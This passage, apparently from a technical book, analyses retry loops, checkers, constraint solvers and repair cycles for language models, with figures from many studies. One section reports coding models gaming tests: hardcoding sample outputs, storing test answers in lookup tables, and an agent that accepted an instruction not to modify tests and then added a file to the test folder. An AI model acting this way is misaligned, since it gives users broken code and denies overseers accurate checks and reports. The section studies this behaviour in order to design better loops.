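The end of a sentence causes the most wasted work. Suppose two words and ten characters remain. GenCP has to choose the second-last word, query the model for the last one, and check whether the lengths add up. If they don't, it tries another word, which amounts to generate-and-test inside the solver. *Large Language Model Meets Constraint Propagation* (Bonlarron, De Maria and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses BERT, a small language model that fills gaps in a text, to suggest candidates for the last word in advance. The solver can then discard pairs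 of the wrong length before choosing the first word.

They also changed the variables from whole words to tokens so that GenCP could use longer words that the model writes in several pieces. The table shows the effect of each change on the 82-character task.

| Version | Calls to the main model | Calls to BERT | Backtracks | Valid sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with whole words | 444 | 0 | 375 | 3 |
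| With tokens | 456 | 0 | 211 | 4 |
| With tokens and looking ahead | 359 | 32 | 170 | 10 |

Together, the changes reduced calls to the main model from 148 to 36 per valid sentence. Most of the drop in backtracks came from the switch to tokens, while looking ahead produced most of the extra sentences. On a task with two sentences of 60 characters each, looking ahead doubled the number of solutions from three to six but raised backtracks from 136 to 193. Looking ahead works only for the last two words. When Bonlarron and colleagues looked further ahead, they found fewer solutions in the same time, probably because BERT predicts poorly when several words in a row are missing.

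### Rules about meaning

To apply a rule token by token, a program has to decide whether a half-written text can still be completed without breaking the rule. Programs can do this for many rules about form, such as matching brackets, field names, forbidden letters and length, but not for most rules about meaning. For example, a program can't tell from half a summary whether the whole will be faithful to its source.

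If there are only a few possible answers, a programmer can turn a rule about content into one about form. For the three talks, the grammar could list the valid schedules, but writing that list would require solving the problem first. When a model writes code, a type checker can filter its tokens so that the types stay consistent. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on how programmers tell models what they want, considers such filtering viable for many syntax problems but says nobody quite knows how well it will work at scale.

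A schema can require a total price field that contains a number, but it can't ensure the number is correct. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), all 21 models produced acceptable JSON more than 84% of the time, but none filled in more than 80.4% of the values correctly. In a test of three models, enforcing the schema during generation changed the accuracy of the values by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

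Logitext, which Oh, Stern and colleagues (2026) describe in *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, applies a solver to rules about meaning by leaving the meaning to a language model. One example is a content policy under which a message is disruptive if it addresses a group, the group is defined by a trait such as nationality or gender, and the message involves bias, violence or genocide. A person marks these five clauses in the text of the policy and writes down how they combine:

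disruptive = C₁ and C₂ and (C₃ or C₄ or C₅)

Suppose a moderation team wants test messages that are disruptive but involve neither violence nor genocide.

1. The solver Z3 proposes a truth value for every clause that satisfies the formula and the request. Here the only possibility is that C₁, C₂ and C₃ are true and the other two are false.
2. A language model writes a message to fit these values.
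3. A language model judges whether each clause is true of the message, and the program compares its verdicts with Z3's values.
4. If any differ, the model revises the message, using a list of the clauses that failed.
5. If the message still doesn't fit after a set number of rounds, the program blocks this combination of truth values and Z3 proposes another.

The solver is most useful when the team wants an example of every kind of disruptive message. Without the ban on violence and genocide, the short formula has seven valid combinations of truth values, because at least one of the last three clauses must be true. A policy with 21 clauses has about two million possible combinations. In tests on five policies, GPT-5 missed over 99% of the valid combinations that Z3 can list. These tests measure how well a model can list combinations from a prompt, which even a simple program does better. Z3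 also counts combinations that no message could match, such as one that involves genocide but not violence.

With 3,000 seconds per task, Logitext produced messages for more combinations than prompting alone, especially with the smaller and faster GPT-5 nano. Z3 found combinations almost instantly, so Logitext spent most of its time writing and judging messages. Logitext also succeeded nearly every time at writing a single message to meet a partial list of requirements, even with GPT-5 nano, while direct prompting of the full GPT-5 did noticeably worse on complex policies.

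The results were more mixed when the task was to classify existing texts. On four of five legal tasks, with 100 examples each, Logitext was more accurate than a prompt with worked examples. On the fifth, it scored 33% and the prompt scored 72%. Oh and colleagues found that a wrong verdict on one clause could make Logitext's answer wrong where a model that read the whole text at once got it right. Some errors came from the annotation, which treated a list of examples as a list of requirements.

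Z3 guarantees that the truth values satisfy the formula, but only the language model judges whether the message matches them. The model may accept a message that doesn't fit or reject one that does. In one of the paper's examples, the message had to contain a political reference but no parties, politicians, political activity or royalty, and the model wrote about a video game with a building like the Capitol. The judge marked all four forbidden topics as present, although it wrote in its explanations that the text contained none of them. If such errors continue until the rounds run out, Logitext blocks a combination of truth values that was possible, and may then report that no suitable message exists when one does.

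## What retries cost and where they stop helping

Each retry takes at least one more model call and one more check. Whether a retry is worthwhile depends on how likely it is to be right and how often the checker accepts a wrong answer. In the simplest case, every attempt has the same chance of success and the checker makes no mistakes.

### Independent tries and a perfect checker

The coverage formula gives a success probability of 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ for a loop of up to N independent tries, each right with probability p. The loop stops as soon as an answer passes, so it makes (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ) / p tries on average, or 1/p if there is no limit.

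A program that guesses at random on the three-talk problem has a 1 in 64 chance of being right on each try. It needs 64 tries on average, has only about a 15% chance of succeeding within ten, and needs 191 tries for a 95% chance. Some of those tries repeat earlier guesses. A program that tried the 64 schedules in random order without repeats would need 32.5 tries on average and at most 64.

Under these assumptions, past failures are never a reason to stop. After nineteen failures, the twentieth try costs the same as the first and is just as likely to succeed, so if the first was worth making, the twentieth is too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, gives the same formula but notes that real success curves are often shallower, because samples are correlated and checkers make mistakes.

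### Why failures come together

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) measured the effect of correlation between tries on 128 competition mathematics problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solved 27% of them on an average try. If every problem had a 27% chance of being solved on each try, ten tries would solve 96% of them. Ten tries actually solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

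An extreme case shows how this happens. Suppose a model has a 54% chance of solving each problem in one half of a set on any try, and no chance of solving the others, so its average success rate is also 27%. Ten tries solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, for a total of about 50%. Each failure is also evidence that the problem is one the model can't solve. After five failures, the chance that the problem is solvable has dropped from 50% to 2%, and the next try has about a 1% chance of success but takes as much compute as the first.

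Retries can solve even problems that a model almost never gets right. With thousands of tries per problem, Llama's coverage in Iyengar's data reached 98%. But a problem that the model solves once in a thousand tries takes a thousand calls on average, and a checker has to reject about 999 wrong answers first.

Switching to another model helps less than one might expect, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B each solved 38 of the 128 problems less than 5% of the time. If their failures had been independent, mixing the two would have added about five percentage points, but it added 1.6. Among software agents, all 175 systems that had submitted results to SWE-Bench Verified failed on the same 26 of its 500 programming issues.

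### The ceiling set by false acceptance

Iyengar also gives a formula for a checker that makes mistakes. Let τ be the probability that the checker accepts a right answer and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Then define

a = τp, the probability that a try is right and accepted

s = τp + f(1 − p), the probability that a try is accepted, right or wrong

The probability that the program ends up with a right answer after at most N tries is

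S = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The first factor, a / s, is the share of accepted answers that are right, and it doesn't depend on N. The second factor is the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as N grows. Retries therefore can't raise S above a / s.

Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of being right (p = 0.2), and the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. The chance that an attempt is both right and accepted is a = 0.2, and the chance that it is accepted at all is s = 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.24. Retries can therefore raise accuracy to at most 0.2 / 0.24, or about 83%.

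| Tries allowed | Right answer | Wrong answer accepted | No answer | Right answer with a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 4.0% | 76.0% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 62.2% | 12.4% | 25.4% | 67.2% |
| 10 | 78.0% | 15.6% | 6.4% | 89.3% |
| 20 | 83.0% | 16.6% | 0.4% | 98.8% |
| No limit | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 100% |

The same checker gives a much lower ceiling on accuracy for harder problems, because more wrong answers reach it for each right one. If it accepts 5% of wrong answers, the ceiling is 95% when half of all attempts are right, 51% when 5% are right, and 17% when 1% are right. So a checker that works well on everyday requests may be nearly useless on the hard ones, which use the most retries.

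Rejecting right answers does less damage than accepting wrong ones. If the checker rejects a fifth of the right answers but never accepts a wrong one, retries can still raise accuracy to 100%, though the loop takes 6.25 tries on average instead of 5. With a single try, however, a rejected right answer is lost. In Iyengar's tests on SWE-Bench Verified, an agent fixed 32.5% of issues in one attempt. When a language model screened the fixes first, that fell to 25.1% because the screening discarded correct fixes.

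If a checker accepts every right answer and a fraction f of wrong ones, then over a small number of tries N, it lowers the success rate by at most N × f compared with a perfect checker. If it accepts one wrong answer in a thousand, the loss over ten tries is at most one percentage point. A proof checker or an exact test of a schedule can easily meet that standard, but a language model acting as judge often can't.

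Asking more judges doesn't always help, because judges share errors too. Iyengar looked at 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics questions and found that a third were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4% and the share of right answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, but barely changed final success. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and nine verdicts raised success by 4.8 points when the program had 64 candidates to choose from.

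### When another try does more harm than good

In the table above, accepted answers are right five times as often as they are wrong, however long the loop runs. A user who accepts those odds on the first try can therefore accept them on the twentieth. But if problems differ in difficulty, the odds get worse with each failure.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) models this with figures from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks with tests. In the paper's model, 58% of tasks are easy, and the language model gets each right 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures can be used to calculate the chance of each outcome on a given try if the tests rejected all the earlier ones.

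| Try | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| Second | 25.7% | 18.6% |
| Third | 15.2% | 21.2% |

A task that reaches a third try is almost certainly hard, and an answer accepted on that try is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the loop should stop after two tries. If it does twice as much harm, the loop should stop after one. If it does ten times as much, the program shouldn't use this model with these tests at all. The calculation assumes tries are free, so any price per call is a further reason to stop.

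Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real samples. When a wrong answer did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted. When mistakes did little harm, the best limit was higher for some models, and the researchers could not explain why the models differed. These models are old, but the argument applies to any mixture of easy and hard tasks with a checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers.

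A program can take the number of attempts into account when it reports a result. By the reasoning in *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), if a checker accepts 1% of wrong answers and only one answer in 50 passes, an answer that passes has about an even chance of being wrong. When human experts reviewed accepted answers, the share that were wrong rose with the number of attempts the model had needed. An answer that passed on the fiftieth try therefore deserves closer review than one that passed on the first, even though both passed the same check.

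### Why better models can fool the same tests more often

A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but a fixed set of tests may catch a smaller share of them. Iyengar found this pattern on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short tasks. The share of wrong programs that passed HumanEval's original tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, with correctness judged by a much larger set of tests. Across 17 models, the rankings by accuracy and by this share were nearly identical.

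The likely reason is that strong and weak models make different kinds of mistakes. A weak model often writes a program that fails on ordinary input, which even a basic test will catch. A strong model's errors are more often in rare cases that the tests don't cover. One wrong program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

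A stronger model's accepted answers can still be more reliable, even when the tests accept a larger share of its wrong programs. If a weak model gets 100 of 1,000 programs right and the tests accept 1.5% of the other 900, or about 14, then 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model gets 900 right and the tests accept 31% of the other 100, only 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models had a higher share of wrong programs among those accepted. They concluded that some weak models could never match one attempt by GPT-4o, however many times they retried, because their accepted answers were right less often than GPT-4o's first answers.

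A false acceptance rate depends on both the model and the checker, so a programmer who changes the model has to measure it again. If the checker gives a score instead of a pass or fail, the programmer can compensate for the change by adjusting the pass mark. Iyengar used 19 scoring models to compare the wrong answers of a larger and a smaller Llama model. With the same pass mark for both, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19. When Iyengar set a separate pass mark for each model, so that 90% of its right answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under only nine, as one would expect by chance.

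### Code that fits the tests instead of the task

The formula for S treats false acceptance as random, but a model that can see the tests may write code that passes them without doing the task. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a manual check of 700 programs that a trained model wrote for programming contests. Sixty of them (8.6%) contained such a shortcut. In 56, the model had written the sample inputs and their expected outputs directly into the program. The other four returned a constant or a trivial guess.

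Of the sixty programs that used shortcuts, 59 failed every hidden test, and the other one also contained a correct general method. The shortcuts therefore hardly affected the model's benchmark score. A loop that checked only the sample cases would probably have accepted many of these programs.

Long projects give agents more room to pass the tests without meeting the specification. In *SpecBench* (2026), coding agents built software from a specification while they could run tests of individual features. Separate, hidden tests then combined several features, as a real user would. Every model could pass all the visible tests on every task but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for more complex tasks and for weaker models. Some agents built features that worked alone but didn't share data with one another. Others stored the test answers in a lookup table instead of building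 the feature.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes subtler cases. An agent working on Carbon, a date-handling library, added a condition to the program because of how one of the visible tests was set up. In another case, an agent working on the web framework Django was told not to modify the tests, acknowledged the instruction, and then created a new file in the test folder anyway. A loop's checks are unreliable if the model can edit them, so the tests should be stored where the agent has no permission to write.

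*Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that a program may pass visible tests and fail hidden ones because of a bug, not an attempt to cheat. The paper therefore counts only confirmed shortcuts, such as values copied from a visible test, and divides them by the number of programs that pass the visible tests. Including failed programs would give a model that can't pass anything a cheating rate of zero.

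The user gets a wrong program whether the cause is an honest error or a shortcut, but the difference matters to the designer of the loop. Extra test cases reduce both, but only if the model doesn't see them. A loop that passes messages from a hidden test back to the model reveals that test.

### One strong try or many cheap ones

The same money can buy one attempt by an expensive model or many by a cheap one. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues compared the two on a calendar scheduling benchmark. With one attempt per problem, o1-mini, an early reasoning model, got 94% right at a total cost of $2.70. GPT-4o-mini, in a loop with an exact checker for up to 50 rounds, got 97% right for $2.48. The extra rounds added little to the bill because GPT-4o-mini was so much cheaper per attempt. On block-stacking problems, a single attempt by o1-mini cost more than a hundred times as much.

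Both models and their prices are long out of date, and the advantage held only because GPT-4o-mini could solve these problems at all. Valmeekam and colleagues also ran the more expensive o1-preview in a loop on harder tasks. The prices below are each bill divided by the number of problems solved.

| Task | Solved in one attempt | Cost per solved problem | Solved with loop | Cost per solved problem |
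|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long block-stacking problems | 26 of 110 | $2.00 | 108 of 110 | $1.29 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 7 of 55 | $6.13 | 24 of 55 | $8.47 |
| Graph colouring | 32 of 50 | $0.83 | 47 of 50 | $1.19 |
| Travel Planner | 18 of 180 | $3.79 | 117 of 180 | $3.69 |
| Trip Planning, ten cities | 8 of 200 | $16.41 | 31 of 200 | $17.27 |

With retries, the cost per solved problem rose on Sokoban and graph colouring. This would be expected if each retry were an independent attempt, because the easy problems would be solved first, leaving the harder ones. On block-stacking, the cost per solved problem fell by a third, perhaps because the checker's feedback made later attempts better than the first. The total cost of the loop was still two to six times that of a single attempt.

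Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, made a similar comparison for people who run models on their own hardware. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model eight tries and a 32-billion-parameter one a single try. They selected the smaller model's answer using tests available to the program and judged it with separate tests, so a wrong answer that passed the first tests still counted as a failure.

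| Benchmark | 7B model, eight tries | 32B model, one try | Speed of the 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% | 2.2 times as fast |
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% | 2.0 times as fast |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% | 5.9 times as fast |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% | 1.3 times as fast |

Eight tries take less than eight times as long as one, because the hardware can run them in parallel. On MBPP+, they took only 1.73 times as long. To produce a token, a chip has to read all the model's weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic, and parallel tries share each reading. The saving depends on spare computing capacity, which a personal computer with one user has but a busy data centre doesn't. A customer who pays by the token would still pay for all eight tries.

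This result is consistent with the findings of Stroebl and colleagues, although both teams used the same two sets of short tasks. A smaller model can catch up if the highest accuracy it can reach with retries exceeds the larger model's accuracy on the first try, which was true here but false for the weakest models in the earlier study. The comparison shows that a small model with retries can replace one try by a large one. It doesn't show that small models are always the better choice, because the 32B model would also have improved with retries.

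Whether retrying a smaller model is better than using a larger one depends on how many tries the smaller model needs to catch up. On two Apple computers, a 3B model matched a 14B model on HumanEval+ within four tries and was faster. On LiveCodeBench it needed sixteen tries, and was slower and used more energy than the 14B model. In a test that allowed more tries, 57% of LiveCodeBench tasks still had no correct candidate after 500.

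Retries also depend on good tests. A compressed version of the 7B model got 46.3% of BigCodeBench tasks right in one try. With 50 tries, it reached 67.9% using the benchmark's visible tests, but only 53.5% using tests it wrote itself. Many right and wrong programs gave the same results on the model's own tests, so no method of counting those results could have separated them.

### Ranking candidates before checking them

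Checking a candidate sometimes takes more time or money than generating it. A full test suite may run for minutes, and a human expert costs more than a model call. In such cases, a program can give each candidate a quick, rough score and fully check only the most promising ones.

For example, suppose that writing and scoring a candidate takes 1 unit of work and checking it takes 10. A fifth of candidates get a high score, and half of those are right, compared with only 2% of the others. A program that checks every candidate uses 11 units per candidate and succeeds with 11.6% of them, so it needs about 95 units per right answer. A program that checks only high scorers uses 3 units per candidate on average and succeeds with 10% of them, so it needs 30 units per right answer.

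Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, prove that when the probabilities are known, the best policy is to check a candidate if its chance of being right exceeds a certain threshold and discard it otherwise. In practice the probabilities are unknown and vary from one problem to the next, so their method, ADAP, starts small.

1. It generates a few candidates and ranks them by score.
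2. It checks the best ones, and stops if one passes.
3. If none passes, it generates a larger batch and adds it to the unchecked candidates from earlier rounds.
4. It ranks the whole pool again, checks more of it, and continues with growing batches.

Easy problems therefore end after a few candidates, and only hard ones use many. The method uses only the order of the scores, so they don't have to be accurate probabilities. It assumes that a candidate with a higher score is at least as likely to be right as one with a lower score.

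With the same prices of 1 and 10 units, ADAP solved every problem. The cheapest fixed policy that also did so cost 2.9 times as much on competition mathematics and 5.5 times as much on LiveCodeBench. A fixed policy with the same budget as ADAP succeeded in 74.4% of trials in mathematics and 88% on LiveCodeBench. But Dughmi and colleagues included only problems that the model had answered correctly at least once, which left 27 of 60 in mathematics. On the other 33, ADAP would have kept enlarging its batches without success, so a real program also needs a spending limit.

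The quick score can also settle some cases alone. In *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, Hajihashemi and Shen (2026) describe a method in which a quick checker accepts answers with high scores and rejects those with low ones. The program sends the uncertain answers in between to an exact checker that uses more resources. It also sends a small random sample of the clear cases, because otherwise it could not detect when the quick checker began to accept wrong answers. It uses the results to adjust the two cut-off points and to choose among several quick checkers. Hajihashemi and Shen prove nonzero bounds on the rates of false acceptance and false rejection, so the method gives up the exact checker's guarantee in return for using that checker less often.

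### Dividing a budget between problems

*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) shows that when many problems share a budget, it is often wrong to give the hardest ones the most tries. If a problem has a success rate of p per try, a try made after k others adds p(1 − p)ᵏ to its chance of being solved. For a problem with p = 0.3, the first try adds 30 percentage points and the tenth adds 1.2. For one with p = 0.01, the first try adds one point. So a program that must fix its plan in advance should give the easier problem ten tries before it gives the harder one any.

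The best plan gives few tries to problems the model is nearly certain to solve, the most to those of middling difficulty, and none to those that are hopeless at the current budget. Bae surveyed 221 papers on dividing computation among inputs and found at least 13 that gave the hardest inputs the most tries. The best of these papers' rules captured at least half of the possible gain over giving every problem the same number of tries when the model solved most problems, but at most 13% when it failed most of them, even when Bae supplied the true success rates.

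With a checker, the program can drop each problem once it is solved and use its remaining tries on the others. If it knows nothing about the unsolved problems in advance, it can do no better than to try them in turn. Past results from a similar model can help it choose. On one difficult workload, with an average of 16 tries per problem, using such results to concentrate on solvable problems raised the share solved from 14% to 27%. Guessing difficulty from the text of the problem, even with strong models, added less than two percentage points.

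False acceptance also removes this gain. If a checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, it has a 56% chance of accepting at least one in 16 tries at a problem the model can't solve, and the program will then count that problem as solved. In Bae's tests, the advantage over taking turns shrank by about 40% at 2% false acceptance and almost vanished at 5%. Rejecting a fifth of right answers made little difference.

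Running tries in sequence takes longer than running them in parallel, but it can save money because the system can stop at the first accepted answer. In Iyengar's tests on programming contest problems, stopping this way used 5% to 25% less of the budget for about the same success. Spending the savings on unsolved problems raised success by about half a point. Iyengar also proposes using a small pilot with known answers to choose the model, the number of tries and the amount of checking. This method came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight on every task, while each fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short of it on at least one task.

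### Retries against a solver

The three methods spend their budgets on different things.

| Method | Cost of each request | Work beforehand | Cost of an impossible request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion checking | One model call and one check | Writing the checker | One call and one check |
| Generate-and-test | Up to N model calls and N checks | Writing the checker | All N calls and checks |
| Constraint solving | Formalisation and solver time | Preparing examples or a modelling language | Formalisation and the time to prove a conflict |

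Solver time can be negligible. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 of Valmeekam and colleagues' basic block-stacking problems in an average of 0.12 seconds each on a personal computer. o1-preview took 40 seconds per problem and solved 97.8%. But Fast Downward received the problems in a formal language, so its time excludes formalisation, which was the slow part when Hao and colleagues planned trips with Z3. Solvers can also time out, and GenCP calls the model many times because it uses it during the search.

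Suppose that formalising and solving a request takes as much compute as three retries and gives a right answer 90% of the time, and that an exact checker catches the other 10% so that the program can start again. A right answer from the solver then takes, on average, as much compute as 3 / 0.9, or about 3.3, retries. Another retry is the better choice only while its chance of success is above 30%.

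This suggests using both retries and the solver. Suppose a model solves half of all requests 80% of the time and the other half 2% of the time. The first try succeeds 41% of the time, so it is worth making. If it fails, the request is probably a hard one and the next try has only a 15% chance, so the program should switch to the solver. On average, this uses the equivalent of 3.0 tries per right answer, compared with 3.3 for the solver alone and 25.6 for retries alone. Retries alone take so many because each hard request needs an average of 50 tries.

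It is an open question whether real tasks resemble this example. The results for retry loops and for solvers on Travel Planner come from separate studies, which used different models and did not equalise spending. A fair comparison would give both methods the same model, requests and budget of money and time. It would count failed tries, checks, repairs to the formalisation and time-outs, and list separately the hours people spent writing checkers or preparing examples. The requests would need to range from small to large and include some impossible ones, since a solver should have the greatest advantage on these.

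A checker that neither method had used would then grade the answers. Otherwise a retry loop would look perfect when graded by its own tests, and so would a solver graded by its own formula. Reporting right answers, wrong answers and refusals at several budgets would show where one method becomes more efficient than the other, which a single average would hide.

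## Loops that undo and redo the same change

In a repair loop, a failed retry can bring back a fault that an earlier repair removed. If this keeps happening, the loop makes and undoes the same change until its budget runs out.

### How the three talks get stuck

Suppose the checker reports one broken rule at a time, and the model responds to each report with the smallest change that satisfies it.

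| Round | A, B, C | Checker's report | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | A is in the forbidden slot 1 | Move A to 2 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 3 | A does not come before B | Move A back to 1 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | A is in the forbidden slot 1 | Move A to 2 |

Every repair fixes the fault the checker reported. But the only valid schedule is 2, 3, 4, which requires moving B and C as well, and the loop never moves them.

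In round 2, the model could have moved B to slot 3 instead, an equally small change. B would then clash with C, and moving C to slot 4 would solve the problem. Counting broken rules wouldn't help the model choose between the two repairs, because the assignments (1, 2, 3), (2, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 3) each break exactly one rule. The count would fall only when C moved to slot 4.

The loop gets stuck because each repair addresses only the latest report, not all three rules together. This is more likely in a large program with many rules. A solver that thrashes also repeats failures, but its systematic search eventually ends.

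### Fixed points and cycles

Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, describe repair as a map f that turns each version of a program into the next:

Cₙ₊₁ = f(Cₙ)

A version is a fixed point if f returns it unchanged. A cycle is a series of versions that leads back to its start, such as the two schedules in the table. If the model always gives the same repair for the same input, then once a version recurs, the versions that followed it recur in the same order. There are only 64 possible schedules, so such a loop must repeat one by the 64th repair.

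A loop can reach a fixed point because the model found a valid schedule or because it failed to produce a usable edit, so reaching one doesn't mean the answer is right.

A loop can leave a cycle if the program samples the model's output at random. Suppose that at the schedule 2, 2, 3 the model moves A back 90% of the time and moves B the other 10%. B then moves on the tenth visit to that schedule, on average. Giving the model its earlier attempts can also break a cycle, because it may respond differently when a schedule comes up again. Neither method guarantees a solution.

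### When another revision lowers the odds

Some loops keep revising an answer that is already right. Let q be the probability that the current answer is right. The repair rate α is the probability that a revision turns a wrong answer into a right one, and the damage rate β is the probability that it turns a right answer into a wrong one. After one more revision, the probability of a right answer is

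q′ = q(1 − β) + (1 − q)α

The change is therefore

q′ − q = (1 − q)α − qβ = α − q(α + β)

This is negative if q > α / (α + β), so beyond that point another revision does more harm than good on average.

The better the first answers are, the easier it is to pass this threshold. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that when most answers start out right, a low damage rate can cancel a much higher repair rate. Suppose 950 of 1,000 answers are right, and a revision repairs 30% of the wrong ones but damages 2% of the right ones. The revision gains 15 right answers and loses 19.

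If α and β stay the same, repeated revision brings q towards α / (α + β) from any starting point, as *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows for a single question. *MarkovScale* (2026) uses the same two-state model to derive conditions under which revision helps. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) concludes from the model that if repair is more likely than damage, a long enough run will leave most answers right.

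Accuracy can stay level while individual answers keep changing, because at the threshold, revisions introduce as many errors as they correct.

The damage rate matters only if the loop continues after finding a right answer. An exact checker prevents this by stopping the loop at the first right answer. The danger is therefore greatest when there is no checker, or when the checker sometimes rejects right answers.

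### Fixing bugs without tests or memory

Wang-Lin and colleagues measured both rates in a loop with no checker. They used 20 programming contest problems and, for each, 40 C++ programs that people had submitted, some correct and some not. In every round, the model saw only the current program and an instruction to fix any bugs, not the contest problem, any test results or its earlier edits. The researchers used hidden tests to decide whether each version was correct.

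The model rewrote the whole file in one version of the experiment and made one small edit per round in the other, quoting the lines to replace and supplying new ones. The table gives the results at temperature 0, where the model always takes its most probable token. The last column applies the formula to the measured rates.

| Model | Edits | Starting programs | Repair rate α | Damage rate β | α / (α + β) |
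|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Small | Correct | 6.2% | 29.3% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Whole file | Correct | 4.0% | 16.5% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Small | Incorrect | 2.3% | 26.1% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Whole file | Incorrect | 10.1% | 7.3% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Small | Correct | 4.1% | 42.4% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Whole file | Correct | 1.6% | 9.9% | 14% |
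| Qwen2.5-7B | Small | Incorrect | 0.4% | 44.0% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Whole file | Incorrect | 1.9% | 6.3% | 23% |

Runs that began with a correct program also have a repair rate, because the model could later repair a program it had damaged. Repair was more likely than damage in only one of the eight rows, and in none when the researchers repeated the experiment with random sampling.

The rates in the first row, α = 0.062 and β = 0.293, show how much harm such a loop could do. If all the programs started out correct, 71% would be correct after one round, 52% after two and 27% after five, and the share would settle near 17%. These figures illustrate the formula and are not a forecast, since real rates differ between programs and many programs stop changing.

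Small edits led to many more cycles than whole-file edits did, and the cycles were longer. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model rewriting the whole file can keep its logic consistent, while one limited to a single edit has to compensate in a later round. The three talks have the same difficulty, because moving A helps only if B and C move too. Some cycles alternated between correct and incorrect code, so whether the user received a working program depended on when the loop stopped.

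In one cycle of length two, Gemini changed `l - k + 1` to `l - k` and then changed it back. Both times, its explanation was an argument against the expression it then inserted.

Many runs that stopped changing the program had not found a correct one. When the model made small edits, a run could stop changing because the model reported no bugs, but also because it replaced lines with identical ones, quoted lines that weren't in the program, or repeated itself until its output was unusable.

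Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a direction in Qwen's internal activations that tracks whether the model judges a program to be buggy. When they pushed the activations away from this direction, the model stopped editing, so it left every correct program intact but repaired none of the incorrect ones. Pushing them toward it made the model report a bug in a correct program that prints "Hello, World!". The same internal signal seems to prompt edits whether or not the program has a bug.

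Both models are small and old, and few programmers would ask for repairs without saying what the program should do. The study shows what can happen when a loop has no stated goal, no tests and no memory, but not how often a modern coding agent with all three would get stuck.

### Losing a correct program

In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B test results and had it repair 30 short Python functions. They forced it to make three revisions each time, even if the first one worked. They varied the feedback and ran each combination of function and feedback type five times, for 150 runs per feedback type and 900 in total.

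One type of feedback was an up-to-date report with details of the failed tests. With these reports, 82.0% of the programs were correct after the first revision, but only 67.3% were correct after the second and 69.3% after the third. Over the same revisions, the share of runs that had produced a correct program at some point rose from 82.0% to 85.3%. In 16% of the runs, therefore, the model produced a correct program but ended with an incorrect one.

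Converted to counts for the 150 runs, the percentages show that the model repaired 4 of 27 wrong programs and damaged 26 of 123 correct ones between the first and second revisions. The repair rate was therefore 15% and the damage rate 21%, which puts the threshold at 41%. Since 82% of the programs were already correct, the formula predicts that this share will fall.

The same rates would also imply a further fall to about 58% at the third revision, but accuracy rose slightly. Only one program became correct for the first time in that revision, while the total number of correct programs rose by three, so at least two programs must have gone from right to wrong and back to right. The rates changed between rounds, so a designer can't measure them once and assume they will hold for the rest of the loop.

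The fall was also specific to this type of feedback, so more rounds don't always make a program worse. With feedback limited to whether the tests had passed, accuracy was 70%, 70% and 72%. Without feedback, it was 69%, 69% and 71%.

### Reports about an older version

A report can mislead the model if it describes an earlier version of the program. To test this, Gao and colleagues gave the model one correct program for each of 27 tasks and asked it to revise the program once, with five runs per task. The model could return the program unchanged. The table shows how many of the 135 runs ended with a broken program.

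| Information given with a correct program | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date report | 5 | 4 |
| No report | 0 | 10 |
| Irrelevant text of the same length | 2 | 17 |
| Report from an earlier, wrong version | 12 | 34 |

In one task, the program had to shift each letter by 4 places. An earlier version had shifted them by 12, and the model had since corrected it. When the smaller model received the old report again, it changed the 4 back to 12 in all five runs. The report gave accurate expected results but described a fault that no longer existed.

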